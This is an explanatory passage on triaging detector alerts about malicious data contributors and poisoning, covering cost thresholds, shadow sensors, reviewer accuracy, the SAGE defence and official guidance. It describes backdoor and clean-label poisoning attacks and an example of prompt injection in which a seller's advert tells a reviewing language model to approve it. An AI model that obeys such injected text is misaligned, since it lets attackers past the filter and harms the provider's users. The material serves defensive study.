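Suppose the mail provider has 100,000 contributors, of whom 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious contributors, which is 95, and 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. Of the 1,094 contributors flagged, 8.7% are malicious.

Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each takes 91 hours. If the detector produces this many every day, the provider needs 11 or 12 full-time reviewers for one spam filter.

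A long run of false alarms also makes it hard to tell whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who clears every flagged account without looking is right 91.3% of the time, while one who confirms every alert catches all 95 malicious accounts but also wrongly confirms alerts against 999 honest people. The provider can check for both habits by secretly adding accounts it knows to be honest or malicious to the queue and counting the reviewer's mistakes on each kind.

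The number of alerts depends partly on the setting the operator chooses. In Marchal and colleagues' tests, F-Secure's detector wrongly flagged 6.1% of benign submissions at its stricter setting and 0.1% at its more lenient one. With 40,000 benign submissions a day, that would mean 2,440 wrong flags at the stricter setting and 40 at the more lenient one. At five minutes each, they would take about 203 hours of work a day or a little over three.

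### When does it pay to act?

A simple rule shows how sure an operator needs to be before responding. Let p be the probability that a flagged contributor is malicious, C_w the cost of acting wrongly against an honest one, and C_m the cost of failing to act against a malicious one. The expected costs are

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_w

cost of doing nothing = p × C_m

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_w is less than p × C_m, which is the same as

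p > C_w ÷ (C_w + C_m)

Suppose missing an attacker harms the provider 20 times as much as wrongly pausing an honest user. Pausing a user is then worthwhile if the probability that they are an attacker is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. An alert is correct 8.7% of the time, so the provider should pause everyone flagged, even though more than nine in ten of them are honest. If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a missed attacker, the threshold for banning is 50%, so an alert alone is far from enough to justify a ban.

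The next table applies each response to all 1,094 alerts, with the cost of one wrongful pause as the unit.

| Response to every alert | Threshold | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 95 attackers left alone, at 20 each | 1,900 |
| Pause | 4.8% | 999 honest users paused, at 1 each | 999 |
| Ban | 50% | 999 honest users banned, at 20 each | 19,980 |

The calculation depends heavily on the number of attackers, which the provider usually doesn't know. If only ten of the 100,000 contributors are malicious, the same detector produces about 1,009 alerts, and 0.9% of them are correct. Pausing every flagged account would then do about 1,000 units of harm and prevent only 190. The provider could estimate the number of attackers by investigating a random sample of accounts, but with 100 attackers it would have to check about 1,000 accounts to find one.

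The harm from a wrong decision is also hard to quantify, and it differs between people. A week's pause hardly affects someone who reports one message a month, but pausing the pharmacist does more harm to the provider and its other users if the pharmacist is the filter's main source of genuine medicine orders. An operator can still use the rule without exact figures. Under the rule, a mild, reversible response needs much less evidence than a severe one, and a response that is right during an attack may be wrong once the attack is over.

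### A second check by machine

An operator can add a second automatic check, slower but more reliable, between the first alert and the reviewer. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed such a check, which they called a shadow sensor, for software that looks for attacks in the data sent to web servers.

Their first detector learns what normal traffic looks like from a recording that may itself contain attacks. To clean the recording, they divide it into three-hour slices and train a small model on each. An attack usually appears in only a few slices, so most of the small models are trained without it and flag it for removal. They then train the detector on what is left. In the main test, one detector that had missed every attack caught all of them after this cleaning.

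On the busiest server, the cleaned detector still wrongly flagged 0.10% of packets, the small units in which data travels. Over 100 hours, that comes to about 775 false alarms, compared with 99 packets from real attacks. Only about 11% of alerts were therefore correct, close to the mail provider's 8.7%.

No person looks at these alerts. The system sends each flagged packet to a copy of the server fitted with tools that detect an attack as it happens. If the packet is harmless, the copy answers the request as usual and the user merely waits longer. Cretu and colleagues calculate the average delay as

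average time = normal time × (1 − f + s × f)

where f is the share of harmless traffic that goes to the copy, and s is how many times slower the copy is. With their slowest tools, s is 44. Diverting 0.10% of traffic then makes the average request only 4.3% slower. With a less precise detector that diverted 10.43%, the average request would take about five and a half times as long. The slow check is practical only if the fast one sends it very little.

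These results are estimates, because Cretu and colleagues took the slowdown from other papers and inferred the copy's classifications from attacks they already knew about. They also warn that such a copy detects only certain classes of attack, and that keeping its data synchronised with the real server can be difficult.

Training data is harder to check this way, because a false report does no damage until a model has learned from it. The closest equivalent is to train a spare copy of the filter on the flagged reports and test it before anyone uses it. This would catch reports that make the filter worse in general, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test messages.

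Even an imperfect second check can save a lot of work. Suppose 80% of flagged malicious accounts fail it, but only 5% of flagged honest accounts do.

- 76 malicious and about 50 honest accounts fail. About 60% of this group are malicious, which is above the threshold for a ban.
- 19 malicious and about 949 honest accounts pass. Only 2% of this group are malicious, which is below the threshold for a pause, so the provider can release them.

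Reviewing the 126 accounts that failed now takes a person about ten and a half hours instead of 91. The rule would allow an automatic ban, but 50 of those accounts belong to honest people, and it may be reasonable to spend a day or two of a reviewer's time to spare them.

The example assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both look at how many medicines a message mentions, the pharmacist will fail the second for the same reason she failed the first, and the provider will become more suspicious of her without having learned anything new. A better second check would use different evidence, such as when the account was opened or which devices it shares with other accounts.

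### How well do people recognise poisoned data?

People can be very bad at spotting poisoned data designed to be invisible. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples when the attacker had altered the image slightly and left its label correct, a result the paper describes as close to chance.

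A reviewer with that error rate would make the mail provider's results worse. The reviewer would clear about 82 of the 95 flagged attackers, at a cost of about 1,630 units, while automatically pausing everyone costs 999. The pause would therefore be better even if the reviewer worked for free and never wrongly condemned an honest user. With these costs, a reviewer has to catch at least 47% of the flagged attackers to do better than the pause, and more once wages are included.

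The 86% figure comes from people looking at single images, so it may not apply to someone investigating an account. A reviewer who can see the account's age, its other reports and its links to other accounts has much more information, and can also write to the user. People are therefore more useful for working out who a contributor is and why their data looks odd than for searching thousands of examples for hidden changes.

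Language models could do the tedious part of this work, since a model could read all 1,094 cases in the time a person needs for a few. But the early results are discouraging. The language model in Furukawa and Oprea's tests did worse than their best ordinary detector, and *Phantom Transfer* found that poisoning could survive checks by even a language model that had a full description of the attack. In both tests, the model's task was to find poisoned text. Neither test covered weighing an account's history and choosing a response, which is closer to a reviewer's job and may suit a language model better.

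An attacker can also write text to make a reviewing language model ignore its restrictions. The NCSC lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the threats developers should know about. A seller might add a line to his adverts saying that a licensed pharmacy sent them and that the reviewer should approve them. A person would probably dismiss this, but a model might approve the adverts. If the provider uses the same model for every case, a wording that works once will probably work many times.

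### Making a few judgements go further

Reviewers can also check a handful of examples very carefully and let software apply what they found to the rest. Han and colleagues designed SAGE to do this with as few as 22 images. In their main tests, the operator has two verified clean images from each of ten classes and two that are known to be poisoned. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a network on a separate collection of photographs to turn images into lists of numbers, so that images of the same kind of thing get similar lists.
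2. Compare each unverified training image with the 22 verified ones, and give the most similar ones much more weight than the others.
3. Add up the weight that belongs to the two poisoned images and divide it by the total weight.
4. Delete the training image if the result is at least 0.5.

The weight in step 2 is e^(τ × similarity), where τ is a number that the network learns. Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to the 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 55 times as much as each clean one, so the result is 0.85 and the software deletes the image. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7 instead, the result would be 0.42 and the software would keep the image.

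The software does not fit a model to the 22 images because they are too few to train a classifier. Training the network took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images but not their labels. Some attacks were meant to change the model's answer for one chosen image, and others planted a backdoor. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

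| Attack | No defence | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Three attacks on a chosen image, CIFAR-10 | 15–100 | 0–5 |
| One of these attacks, Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 10 |
| Backdoor: Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 |
| Backdoor: Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 |
| Backdoor: Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 |
| Backdoor: Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 |

For the attacks on a chosen image in CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It deleted between 769 and 995 images in total, so between a third and a half of the deletions were mistakes, amounting to at most about 1% of the clean images. EPIC, a rival method that uses no verified examples, deleted over 20,000 images to reach the same 5% attack success in one of these tests. SAGE was much less effective against the backdoors, where an attack still worked 46% of the time.

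The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took two examples from each class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they picked the examples at random. Random selection left some classes without examples, so the software compared their images with examples from other classes. For the same reason, the mail provider could include a pharmacist's genuine order among its verified messages.

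Finding two poisoned examples may take far more work than you would expect from the number 22. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake has to look at about 200 random images to find two, and one who misses 86% of the poisoned images has to look at about 1,400. SAGE therefore makes most sense after an incident, when the operator already has a few examples of the attack and wants to find the rest.

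It also depends on the reviewers judging those few images correctly. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if a poisoned image is among the clean ones, but they report that in another defence, one poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made the detector worse than chance. They also didn't test attackers who know about SAGE. Such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two of them are a poor guide to the rest. Each image might then be less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

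### How quickly should the provider respond?

When a response is instant, an attacker learns immediately which attempts failed. Suppose the provider rejects drug-related reports from accounts below a secret minimum age, somewhere between one and 64 days. A seller with accounts of many ages can keep trying one from the middle of the remaining range, ruling out half of the possibilities each time, and find the limit in six attempts. If the provider responds within seconds, he can do this in an afternoon. If it responds once a week, he needs six weeks, unless he risks many accounts at once.

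Stein and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and defender as a four-phase cycle. The attack begins, the defender detects it and prepares a response, the response works for a while, and then the attacker notices and changes the attack. The defender wants the first two phases to be short and the last two to be long.

Stein and colleagues argue for responding quickly and hiding the response, because a slow response would lengthen the phases that favor the attacker. For example, the owner of a suspected phishing account could still see the messages they had sent, but nobody else could. They also recommend basing rules on things that are hard for attackers to change. An attacker can easily reword a message, but avoiding a rule based on internet addresses may require a network of hijacked computers.

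Stein and colleagues argue for speed because attacks on Facebook grew quickly. In one phishing campaign, each hijacked account helped to hijack others, and the number of messages rose steeply until the system detected the attack in its eighth hour. They would rather respond today with a 2% false positive rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000, because they judge that waiting for a better classifier does more harm than the extra false positives.

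That argument is weaker for training data. A poisoned report does nothing until training uses it, so a provider that retrains every night has until the evening to decide. It can quarantine the report at once, without any visible sign, and take another week to decide whether to ban the account. The seller can't see which reports went into training. He can only send test messages and watch how the filter handles them, which is slower and less conclusive than seeing a report refused. A system that learns continually has only minutes to decide, but it can also hold back the data first and deal with the account later.

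Concealment harms honest contributors, who can't object to a decision they don't know about. If the provider silently ignores the pharmacist's reports, she may go on sending careful ones for months. The provider could limit this by setting a deadline for each silent quarantine, after which it must either release the reports or have someone check them. It could also tell users as soon as it restricts their accounts, since an attacker will notice the restriction anyway.

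### What official guidance recommends

The NCSC gives people two regular tasks. They verify the change when a model that is still learning drifts too far, and they review the filters and the data those filters have caught, because attackers may find ways around the filters. How often a person should test an updated model depends on the application and on how much risk the organisation accepts.

These suggestions fit the cost rule fairly well, since they leave routine filtering to software and use people where a mistake would matter more. But the NCSC supports them with reasoning rather than tests of how well reviewers do the job. It also notes that researchers have tested automatic ways of finding poisoned data mainly in academic settings. It therefore advises developers to use untrusted data only as a last resort, though developers of a spam filter that learns from its users can hardly do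 that.

The taxonomy from NIST (2025) rests on much more experimental work, but its sections on poisoning don't discuss whether a program or a person should choose the response. They list ways to clean data, train more robust models and inspect finished ones, with the limits of each. NIST calls attacks on a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from. It also notes that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers, and that two of them, including spectral signatures, failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. An operator whose data isn't images should therefore test a defence on that data before letting it delete anything automatically.

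According to the NCSC, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques draws on real-world observation, demonstrations by security teams and academic research into what is possible. An entry in ATLAS is a good reason to consider an attack, but does not by itself mean that anyone outside a laboratory has carried it out.

Marchal and colleagues advise operators to consider a managed monitoring service, in which specialists watch the system, when automatic detection isn't precise enough. Their own detector flagged about 40 submissions a day, few enough for one person to check in a morning. They investigated 20 of the clients it flagged repeatedly and found something unusual that could explain the flags for 19 of them. They could see what each client was doing, while the annotators in the study that Han and colleagues cite had only the images. The evidence for involving people is therefore stronger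 when those people can investigate the contributor than when they can only inspect the data.
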